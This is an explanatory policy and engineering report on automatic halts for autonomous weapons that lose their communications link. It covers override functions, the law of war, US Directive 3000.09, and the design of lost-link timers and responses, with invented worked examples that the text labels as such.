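# Automatic Halts in Autonomous Weapons That Operate Without Communications

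## Weapons that work without a data link, and what a live override does

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the US Defense Department's directive on the subject. The experts who discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) settled on a similar definition in 2026 that also refers to loss of life. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the definition includes weapons armies have used for decades, such as landmines, missiles that home on radar transmitters, and interceptors that shoot down other missiles. It also includes weapons with a live override, which lets an operator stop them in real time after release.

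A live override needs a data link, the channel (usually radio) that carries commands to the weapon and returns video, position and status. A link is lost when the weapon and operator have no usable contact, and degraded when it works only slowly, intermittently or in part. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can cut a link. An enemy can also cut it by jamming, which drowns out the radio signal, or can try spoofing, which imitates a signal so that the receiver accepts false data.

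Jamming can target either the operator's link or the satellite signals a weapon navigates by. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reports that Russia's newer drones and cruise weapons follow a route by satellite navigation, so Ukraine has to jam the satellite signals rather than an operator's link. A weapon that has lost its operator's link but still has a good position fix can at least stay inside a boundary on a map.

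Once a weapon loses contact, any means of stopping it must already be on board. An automatic halt is any rule set before release that makes the weapon stop, pause or disarm itself without a human command. How much the rule has to do depends on why the weapon is out of contact.

### Three ways of being out of contact

In the least autonomous case, a person picks the target and the weapon finishes the attack alone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how this works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The on-board system then steers the drone into the chosen point with no further input. The Institute for the Study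 of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drone as saying that it works on the same principle. Strictly, neither is an autonomous weapon in this mode, because a person selects the target, but that person may no longer be able to cancel the attack.

Other weapons are designed to have a link but keep operating when they lose it. When jamming starts, the pilot of a VGI-9 can engage a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. This doesn't affect the choice of target. By contrast, the software of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can capture a fixed target in an emergency without the operator, according to a description quoted in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Jamming may turn such a weapon from a supervised one into an autonomous one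 at a time the enemy chooses.

The term "fail-safe" can mislead a safety engineer here. Wood and colleagues use it for autonomy that takes over on loss of contact, and CSIS uses it for cruise control. Both mean that the mission continues despite the failure, whereas in safety engineering a fail-safe device responds to a failure by entering the state least likely to hurt anyone.

Finally, some weapons are designed to search for targets without a link. Many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive on, can work this way. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, is an old example, and Wood and colleagues place it among weapons that make the final selection of targets within limits people have set in advance. A newer example is ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap. CSIS reports that ZIR can accept an uploaded mission to find and attack targets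 inside a specified zone without any communication. Underwater weapons are hard to reach by radio because seawater absorbs most radio waves within metres. Sound carries farther but travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a stop signal sent from 30 kilometres away would take 20 seconds to arrive. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, was moored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine.

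These searching weapons best fit the warning in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The warning fits a locked-on drone much less well, because its pilot has seen the target.

It is hard to tell how common the searching kind is among modern drones. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that a fully autonomous system did not yet exist, though some devices had parts of one. A Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns told the BBC that his firm did not offer automatic firing because it feared the software would confuse Ukrainian soldiers with Russian ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that no one has fielded a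 system that is autonomous for an entire mission, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. It later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which suggests that even specialists use the term loosely.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

The strongest argument for giving weapons this independence comes from the use of cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine. The operator flies an FPV drone using video goggles that show the view from its forward camera. The common type is single-use and flies into the target, detonating a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, as a former operator explained in War on the Rocks. Drones of all types now carry out most strikes. CSIS put their share at roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put it at 95 percent of battlefield strikes that September (Thomas 2026,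 *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Nearly all of these machines originally depended on a data link, and most of them fall or drift off course when they lose it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that hit rates had dropped and that jamming was the main problem. CSIS collected its own figures from interviews with Ukrainian officials, operators and manufacturers.

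| Who gave the figure, and when | Hit rate, flown by hand | Hit rate with on-board guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024, in The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | around 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS, March 2025, overall estimate | about 10–20% | about 70–80% |
| CSIS, March 2025, front-line operators | 10–15% for most cheap FPV missions; 30–50% for highly skilled operators | none given |

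The gain looks large under every estimate, but its size depends on the starting hit rate. CSIS says strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which matches a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80. From 10 percent the gain would be seven- or eightfold, and for an expert who already hits half the time it would be about one and a half times. The estimates of drones used per target are more consistent. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is five to ten at the old rates of 10 to 20 percent and fewer than one and a half at the new rates of 70 to 80 percent. CSIS reports a fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

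These are estimates from people who fly, buy or sell the equipment. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a drone counted as a hit may have missed the vulnerable part of a tank. The estimates also don't separate jamming from other causes of misses. Hand-flown drones missed roughly 50% to 90% of the time, but some of those misses were due to inexperienced pilots, hills, moving targets and a video delay of two to three seconds. On-board guidance helps with several of these problems.

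CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable object out to roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from a kilometre away no longer needs its pilot when it reaches the jammed zone. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot's account of a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which his unit could not have hit without such help. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that longer-range drones now also switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, and that they navigate without satellites by matching camera images of roads and rivers against stored pictures.

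The technology spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the 2025 CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that by July 2026 on-board targeting was in large-scale use on short-range FPVs and was spreading to the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, undated but evidently from 2026, lists more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes, and the ministry aims to equip every front-line drone. It gives no current share, so use in 2026 was widespread but there is no reliable percentage. The ministry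 also maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on every target, which would put these drones in the mildest of the three cases.

Instead of relying on autonomy to withstand jamming, a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but while it holds, a live override remains possible. Anyone who argues that jamming makes a weapon without a link necessary therefore has to explain why a cable would not work.

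### The four jobs of a live override

An override has four parts, including the button that people often treat as the whole. Suppose a pilot has sent a drone to attack a military lorry, and a bus pulls up beside the lorry.

Somebody has to learn that the situation has changed. The drone's camera may show the bus, but much of what matters will never appear on camera, such as a ceasefire, a message that the lorry is carrying prisoners, or a friendly unit that has moved forward. People hear about these by radio, by telephone or from a colleague at the next desk.

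Somebody then has to judge what the change means, such as whether the bus is carrying civilians or troops, or whether the lorry is still worth attacking if it is full of civilians. The answer may depend on the attack's purpose and on what the commander knows about the rest of the battle.

The order to stop must then reach the weapon, and the weapon must authenticate it. An enemy could easily switch off a weapon that accepted any stop signal.

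The last step is to confirm that the order took effect. Without receiving a confirmation signal from the weapon or seeing it turn away, the operator cannot tell whether the attack was cancelled or is still under way, and so does not know whether to warn anybody.

A degraded link can lose some of these functions and keep others. Jamming disrupts receivers, and near a protected target it disrupts the drone's. Commands may therefore fail while video still reaches the pilot, who can see the bus arrive but cannot stop the attack. If the video fails and commands still get through, the pilot can order a stop but cannot see a reason to, or check whether it worked.

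A working link does not guarantee an override either. After the VGI-9 locks on, a pilot who still has contact can make small corrections to the drone's path, according to CSIS. Steering a drone towards a tank's thinner armour is a lesser power than calling off the attack. An override also depends on staffing. According to CSIS's 2026 paper, a typical strike with a single FPV drone takes three to six people, including one who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. If one operator has to watch twenty drones, that person may not be able to do the necessary learning and judging, even with a perfect link.

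### The point of no return

Every attack has a point after which even a perfect override cannot stop it. For an artillery shell, that point is the moment of firing. For a guided weapon, it comes when the time left before impact is shorter than the time needed to do the first three jobs and turn the weapon away.

In an invented but plausible example, a drone locks on at 1,000 metres and closes at 25 metres a second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. Then a bus pulls up. The picture reaches the pilot 2 seconds late, the pilot needs 6 seconds to notice the bus and decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone needs 3 seconds to swing clear. The total is 12 seconds, or 300 metres of flight, so an override comes too late if the drone is closer than that when the bus pulls up. The drone itself could still turn away until it was 75 metres out, so for about nine seconds only something on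 board could stop the attack.

If a jammer with a 300-metre radius is placed beside the lorry, the command has to arrive before the drone enters the jammed zone. Seeing, deciding and sending take 9 seconds, so the pilot's last chance moves back from 300 metres to 525. In this example, jamming takes away 9 of the pilot's 40 seconds of control. Jamming over a wider area could take away all 40.

Lacking a live override matters far more for a weapon that loiters and searches. Suppose that events that should cancel an attack occur in the target area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 0.1 percent over the drone's 40-second run and about 18 percent over a two-hour search. The rate is made up, and not every event would coincide with an attack, but the comparison shows why armies have always accepted shells that nobody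 can call back. It also shows why that acceptance is weak support for releasing a weapon to search for targets alone for an afternoon.

### Families of automatic halt

With no operator able to intervene, an automatic halt must rely on what the weapon carries, which may be only a clock and a map. Some halts use sensors and software to learn about the situation and judge whether to stop, while others stop the weapon after a set time. None can confirm anything to an operator while the link is down.

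A lost-link response is what the weapon does after it detects that it has lost contact, such as flying home, circling or landing. An expiring permission is authority to attack that lapses after a set interval unless a person renews it. A geofence is a stored boundary outside which the weapon may not attack or travel, and similar limits can cap how long it operates and how many strikes it makes. An abort condition is a state of the target, the surroundings or the weapon that cancels the attack if the on-board sensors detect it. In a defensive hold, the weapon starts no attack and fires only at what it classes as an incoming threat. The last group of halts puts the weapon out of action. Self-destruct destroys it, self-deactivation leaves it inert because a part it needs, such as a battery, has run out, and self-neutralisation uses an internal mechanism to make it safe.

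## What the law of war and military policy require when contact is lost

Whether any of these halts is good enough is first a legal question. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not, though the US military, in its *Law of War Manual*, accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The treaty doesn't mention data links. Its drafters had pilots, gunners and commanders in mind, and most of the legal argument about weapons out of contact is about how to apply their wording to uncrewed machines.

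### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol sets a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must also do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must not launch the attack if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

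Article 57(2)(b) continues to apply after release. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a bus pulls up beside the lorry and the pilot expects excessive deaths, the pilot has to break off the attack, but jamming that cuts the video would prevent the pilot from seeing the bus.

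The clause on planning names the people it binds, but 57(2)(b) doesn't, which leaves open to whom the grounds for stopping an attack must be apparent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 1987 commentary on the treaty, took 57(2)(b) to bind mainly the people carrying out the attack, which at the time meant someone in a cockpit or at a gun.

On the narrow reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack belongs to people and does not arise when no person can know that the attack should be stopped. According to the *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks bind persons, and a weapon need not make legal determinations. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that Article 57(2)(b) extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher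 argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such and that the law requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. In *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), Mark Roorda places human control in the planning before the weapon is released.

Richard Moyes (2016) defends a more demanding reading in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, written for the campaign group Article 36. He argues that the law assumes a person makes a legal judgement about each attack, and that when a weapon ranges widely for a long time, one judgement has to cover many strikes. In 2021, the ICRC recommended new rules on autonomous weapons that would require effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. Because this was a proposal for new rules, it is weak evidence that Article 57 already requires a live override.

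In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Marco Sassòli is open to the idea that autonomous weapons could comply with the law. But he points out that the military advantage of destroying a target changes during a battle, so a weapon would need constant updates on operations and plans to judge whether harm is excessive. A weapon without a communications link gets no updates, so it can't tell when destroying a lorry no longer offers a military advantage, even if its sensors might detect that the lorry is really an ambulance.

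### Whether "feasible" excuses the user

The narrow reading seems the better account of Article 57(2)(b) taken alone, since people can't act on information that nobody has. But that reading doesn't entitle a user to release a weapon that cannot be recalled and then plead that recall was impossible. Britain's 1998 declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, which the user made when other options may have been available.

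Even Schmitt and Thurnher, who favour the narrow reading, hold that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon where another available system would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. If a fibre-optic drone can reach the lorry and is as likely to hit it, the commander has little justification for sending a drone that nobody can stop. That choice is much easier to justify if the target is beyond the reach of any cable and jammers cover the approach.

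The commander still has to reduce the risk by other means. The *Law of War Manual* suggests that the duty to take precautions may be greater for someone using a more autonomous weapon. Its examples of precautions include monitoring the weapon or building in a mechanism that deactivates it after a certain time. The law can therefore require an automatic halt where one is feasible.

In the invented example, the two-hour search had an 18 percent chance of an event that should cancel the attack. Cutting the search to 30 minutes would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. A user who knows those figures can't treat such an event as a surprise, and must take the risk into account before releasing the weapon.

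### The weapons review

Article 36 of the same treaty applies even earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. Losing the link is part of normal use for a drone built to fly through jamming, so they must examine what it does without the link as thoroughly as what it does under supervision.

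A legal review can approve a weapon with conditions. A reviewer might allow a weapon to search for targets over open sea for up to 30 minutes but prohibit its use over a town. Approval then depends on the automatic halt that enforces those conditions, and a software update that changes the halt can amount to a different weapon. The main weakness of these reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to conduct them systematically.

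### Directive 3000.09 and the missing sentence on lost communications

The most detailed national policy is US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both also require three top officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

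The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Kahn (2023) makes this point in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, in response to readers who took the directive for a moratorium. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change", but several of the changes matter for weapons that are out of contact.

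| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not then select and engage new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot finish within them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
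| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending a crewed base, or on board a crewed platform | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver of the review for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | Waiver clause has no such exception |

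The 2012 rule on lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, meaning weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The rule appeared in the list of exemptions from senior review, so a design that broke it needed the review but was not forbidden. A drone with a VGI-9 module that lost contact and continued to the target its pilot had locked would have complied, but a drone that responded to jamming by picking its own target would not.

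The 2023 text keeps part of the rule in its requirements for senior review. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, interprets the new wording to mean that any autonomous mode triggers the review. A drone that starts choosing targets when it loses its link has such a mode, and it no longer matters whether the platform is crewed.

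The 2023 directive no longer includes an explicit instruction to designers about losing the link. It mentions communications degradation only in its definition of "failure", alongside jamming and spoofing. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, already included it. The 2023 directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. That wording leaves considerable room for interpretation.

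The word "intended" is also open to interpretation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. The lost-link setting on such a weapon could determine whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

The same article describes a harder case. Twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at that formation, which counts as a selected target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A person could decide at that point if the swarm had a communications link, but without one somebody has to decide before launch.

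### Finish, terminate or obtain input

Suppose a commander gives a weapon 40 minutes inside a set area, and it loses its link after 10 minutes. The time-and-area clause does not require it to stop at that point. The clause applies when the weapon cannot complete the engagement within its limits, so the weapon may keep attacking for another 30 minutes with nobody monitoring it.

At minute 40, the weapon must terminate or get input from an operator. The 2012 wording left a manufacturer some room to argue that a weapon had "sought" input if it sent a request and heard nothing, although the words "before continuing" count against that argument. The later wording, "obtain", rules it out. A weapon without a link cannot obtain input, so it has to terminate or, on a generous reading, suspend its attack until contact returns. An operator could approve another 20 minutes in advance in case the link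 fails, but that would only change the limit to 60 minutes.

The clause has two gaps. First, the commander sets the limits and the directive gives no maximum, so a week over an entire sea might qualify. Second, the directive's glossary does not define "engagement". If an engagement starts only when the weapon has found a target, the clause limits the final seconds of an attack but not the search before it. Scharre reads the clause more broadly, to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That reading fits the clause's purpose better, but a reviewer should still make sure the search limit is written down separately.

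### Defensive weapons and testing

The local-defence provision exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review, because a crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot. The weapons must be defending against sudden attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers, and they may select equipment but not people as targets. In 2012 they also had to be protecting a base or platform with people present, which meant, as Scharre notes, that someone nearby could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

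The 2023 version removed that safeguard. A networked weapon may now be far from the base it protects, and supervised weapons may defend uncrewed vehicles without the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Supervision of such a weapon can depend entirely on a data link. The exemption still covers only weapons designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A remote gun designed to keep firing without its link arguably does not meet that definition while the link is down, and so should go to senior review.

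The testing rules apply to halts more directly. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After any later change, they must check that critical safety features still work. The directive also refers to a "state transition matrix", a chart of how a system moves between operating states. Lost link, paused and disarmed are all such states, so an update that changes when a weapon moves between them may call for retesting the whole system. The 2012 directive required testing for every new or revised state, but since 2023 the Pentagon's director of operational testing has decided whether it is needed.

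Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. Kahn cites a 2019 report to Congress that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and found no evidence as of March 2023 that this had changed. The waiver in the table doesn't remove every review requirement, because the 2023 directive also requires legal reviews in a separate section that the waiver clause doesn't mention.

### The 2026 review

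A Pentagon order of 9 January 2026 required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took it to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the order had "apparently" removed the directive's human-judgement requirement.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, which suggests that the directive was still in force. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That describes the policy poorly, because the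 directive defines, and allows for, weapons that select targets with no further action by an operator.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor a weapon with no link, so a literal reading would be stricter than anything in the 2023 directive. A tested automatic halt might satisfy the requirement if it applies to the design as a whole. The update could settle the question in favor of either reading.

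The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no update appears to have been published, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never be public.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill before Congress that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. An automatic halt might count as a method of termination, but it cannot give an operator manual control over a weapon that cannot receive commands. Unless the final text makes an exception for lost links, it could rule out the searching weapons for which these halts matter most.

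Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new Pentagon command for uncrewed weapons is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

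### What allies have promised about switching weapons off

The 2023 directive incorporates a Pentagon principle that AI systems should be "governable", meaning that they can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can disengage or deactivate them if they show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted nearly the same wording in its 2021 principles for military AI, as did the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration's first version, in February 2023, called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. By that November, the text listed deactivation as one example of an appropriate safeguard.

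All of these texts cover *unintended* behaviour, which is a narrower trigger than the one in Article 57. If a bus parks beside the lorry that a drone was sent to destroy, and the drone still hits the lorry, it is behaving as its makers intended. A weapon could therefore fully satisfy the deactivation principle and still have no means of halting the attack when the bus arrives.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand on the system's operation. A weapon out of contact could therefore still count as under human control, provided it can detect when it has reached those limits and then stops.

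## Deciding when contact is lost and what the weapon does next

A rule that applies "when contact is lost" needs a test for when that has happened, and radio links rarely fail all at once. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare losing a link to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel. The voice breaks up, and fragments still get through for a while before the call drops. A designer has to choose the point in that decline at which the weapon begins its lost-link response.

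### Heartbeats, timers and thresholds

The usual method uses a heartbeat, a short check signal that the operator's station sends at regular intervals. Each valid heartbeat restarts an onboard timer, and if the timer reaches its limit, the weapon treats the link as lost. *DesCert* (2022) describes such a rule for a civil drone. After 3 seconds without a heartbeat, the drone goes to a preset rally point, loiters there and tries to reconnect for 5 seconds. If that fails, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission. The drone also keeps a strike counter and goes home at three strikes because the link is too unreliable.

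A heartbeat is so small that it can get through when little else can, so some systems also measure signal quality. *Mobility Support for Cellular Connected Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) describes how a mobile phone regularly checks a reference signal from the network, starts a timer when it detects problems, and declares the link failed if the timer runs out. The phone also declares a failure after resending data too many times.

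*Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, defines a link as lost when it has been too poor for the pilot to manage the flight in a safe and timely manner for longer than a set "decision time". Anything shorter is an interruption, which includes long delays and corrupted data as well as silence. The printed start date for these standards was 26 November 2026, but they are probably not yet in force. Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on ICAO's drone panel, reported a postponement to November 2028.

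ICAO's approach suits weapons better than a bare heartbeat does. Suppose the link to the drone attacking the lorry develops a 20-second delay. Heartbeats still arrive at their normal rate, so the timer never runs out, but every order to stop arrives 20 seconds late. A time stamp on each heartbeat would expose the delay. Heartbeats also don't show whether the weapon's video is reaching the operator, who may be looking at a blank screen while they arrive normally. To detect that failure, the weapon needs the station to report back what it is receiving.

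### Choosing the timer

A short timer can halt the weapon during a brief outage, while a long one lets it travel far before it reacts to a real loss. Suppose a mission has 200 brief outages whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 seconds, so that longer outages are increasingly rare. The chance that an outage outlasts a timer of *T* seconds is then e^(−*T*/4), and the expected number of false halts is 200e^(−*T*/4). Suppose also that the link fails permanently once. The last column shows the probability that the permanent failure is the cause when the timer runs out.

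| Timer | Expected false halts | Distance covered at 50 metres a second | Chance that the link is really gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 94 | 150 m | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 16 | 500 m | 6% |
| 21 seconds | 1 | 1,050 m | about 50% |
| 30 seconds | 0.1 | 1,500 m | 90% |
| 240 seconds | almost none | 12 km | almost 100% |

A weapon can have 16 false halts only if it resumes after each one. If the response is irreversible, the first false halt ends the mission. With a 10-second timer, this happens after about 12 outages on average.

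On these figures, each tenfold cut in false halts requires only about 9 more seconds on the timer, or 460 metres of travel. This result depends on the exponential distribution, but hills and buildings cause outages that last as long as the weapon stays behind them. If just 5 of the 200 outages came from hills and averaged a minute, the 30-second timer would produce about 3 false halts instead of 0.1. Designers therefore need more than an average outage length. They need recorded outages from similar terrain, including the longest ones.

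The last two timers in the table come from civil aviation. Sakakeeny and colleagues report that a 2020 ICAO working paper proposed a timer of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. A weapon could likewise use a shorter timer near a town than over open sea.

Even a 10-second timer may be too long for a drone that has already locked on. In the earlier example, the drone had only 9 seconds between entering the jammed zone and its last chance to turn away. A 10-second timer would run out 50 metres from the target, too late to turn away, and a 30-second timer would run out well after impact. The lost-link response therefore matters mainly for weapons that are still travelling or searching.

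Designers can avoid much of the trade-off with two timers. After 10 seconds of silence the weapon suspends its authority to attack but continues on its route, and after 30 seconds it also changes its route. The 16 false halts then become only pauses in the authority to attack. If outage lengths are exponentially distributed, an outage that has already lasted 10 seconds will last another 4 seconds on average, so the pauses total about 66 seconds over the mission. ICAO's standard requires a pilot to act before an aircraft that has lost its link returns to its normal state. If the weapon also waited for its operator to act, and the operator took 10 seconds each time, the pauses would still total less than four minutes.

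Making a person confirm the restart also guards against old orders. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of a drone that receives a command to fire just before losing contact. The guide advises limiting how long undelivered messages stay valid. Otherwise a weapon might reconnect and carry out an order to fire that made sense ten minutes earlier but no longer does.

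### Continue, wait, return, go inert or self-destruct

The same guide says that a system should enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communication for a preset time. It defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk in the circumstances, and notes that an armed weapon counts as safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". A manufacturer's promise that a weapon enters a safe state on losing contact is therefore of little use unless the manufacturer specifies the state.

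Civil designs often go through several responses in order. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone hovers during a temporary loss of service and returns to base after a permanent one. If it has lost its navigation as well, it makes an emergency landing, and if it can't do that safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. A weapon can follow a similar sequence, but its designers also have to decide whether it may still attack at each step.

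**Continuing** is the most predictable response, which is why civil aviation uses it at first. Under the procedures that Sakakeeny and colleagues describe, a drone that has lost its link generally holds its route for a set period and changes its transponder code to 7400. The code alerts air traffic controllers, who can then move other aircraft out of the way. A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that controllers hear about the loss within 2 minutes, and that the drone make no turn for at least 4 minutes after they receive its route. A weapon over enemy territory can hardly broadcast that nobody is controlling it, so it loses much of the safety that civil drones gain by continuing.

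Continuing to fly also differs from continuing to attack. The case for finishing an attack is good when a person approved the target seconds ago, and gets weaker as that judgement ages. Under the Pentagon's guide, a weapon with unexpected communication problems should not select and engage any target a person hasn't already selected, and earlier approvals should have an expiry time. This goes further than the sentence missing from the 2023 directive, because that sentence covered only semi-autonomous weapons. But the guide is advice and predates the 2023 directive, so it doesn't fill the gap.

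Continuing is most dangerous when the weapon's estimate of its own position is also wrong. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania accuses Russia of steering Ukrainian drones onto allied soil, and links the case to spoofing. A drone that continues its route from a wrong position estimate may attack in the wrong country.

**Waiting** makes sense because most outages are short. The weapon can resume its mission as soon as contact returns, or do something else if it doesn't. But a circling drone uses fuel and gives defenders time to find it, and the link may never return if the drone waits in a jammed area. The wait therefore needs a time limit, and the weapon must keep enough fuel for whatever it does next.

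**Returning** takes the weapon out of the jammed area, where it may regain contact, and saves an expensive machine. *System Considerations*, a page from a US Navy manual, requires drones to have a means of automatic recovery when they lose their link. But a returning weapon may be armed and heading towards its own side. The Pentagon's guide recommends designs that let crews make the weapons identifiably safe on recovery, and that protect people at the recovery site. Returning also needs a position fix, which jamming may have blocked along with the link, and an enemy might follow the weapon back to its launch crew. Many cheap attack drones can't return because they carry too little energy for the trip home.

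**Going inert** means the weapon disarms itself wherever it is. On land this may be the best response, since a vehicle can stop and disarm without hurting anyone. An aircraft that disarms still has to come down, and its explosive may remain dangerous to whoever finds it. An enemy may also capture the inert weapon. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy* cites China's seizure of an American underwater drone in late 2016. If the weapon can re-arm on command, a false halt is less serious, but an enemy who captures the weapon gets a working one.

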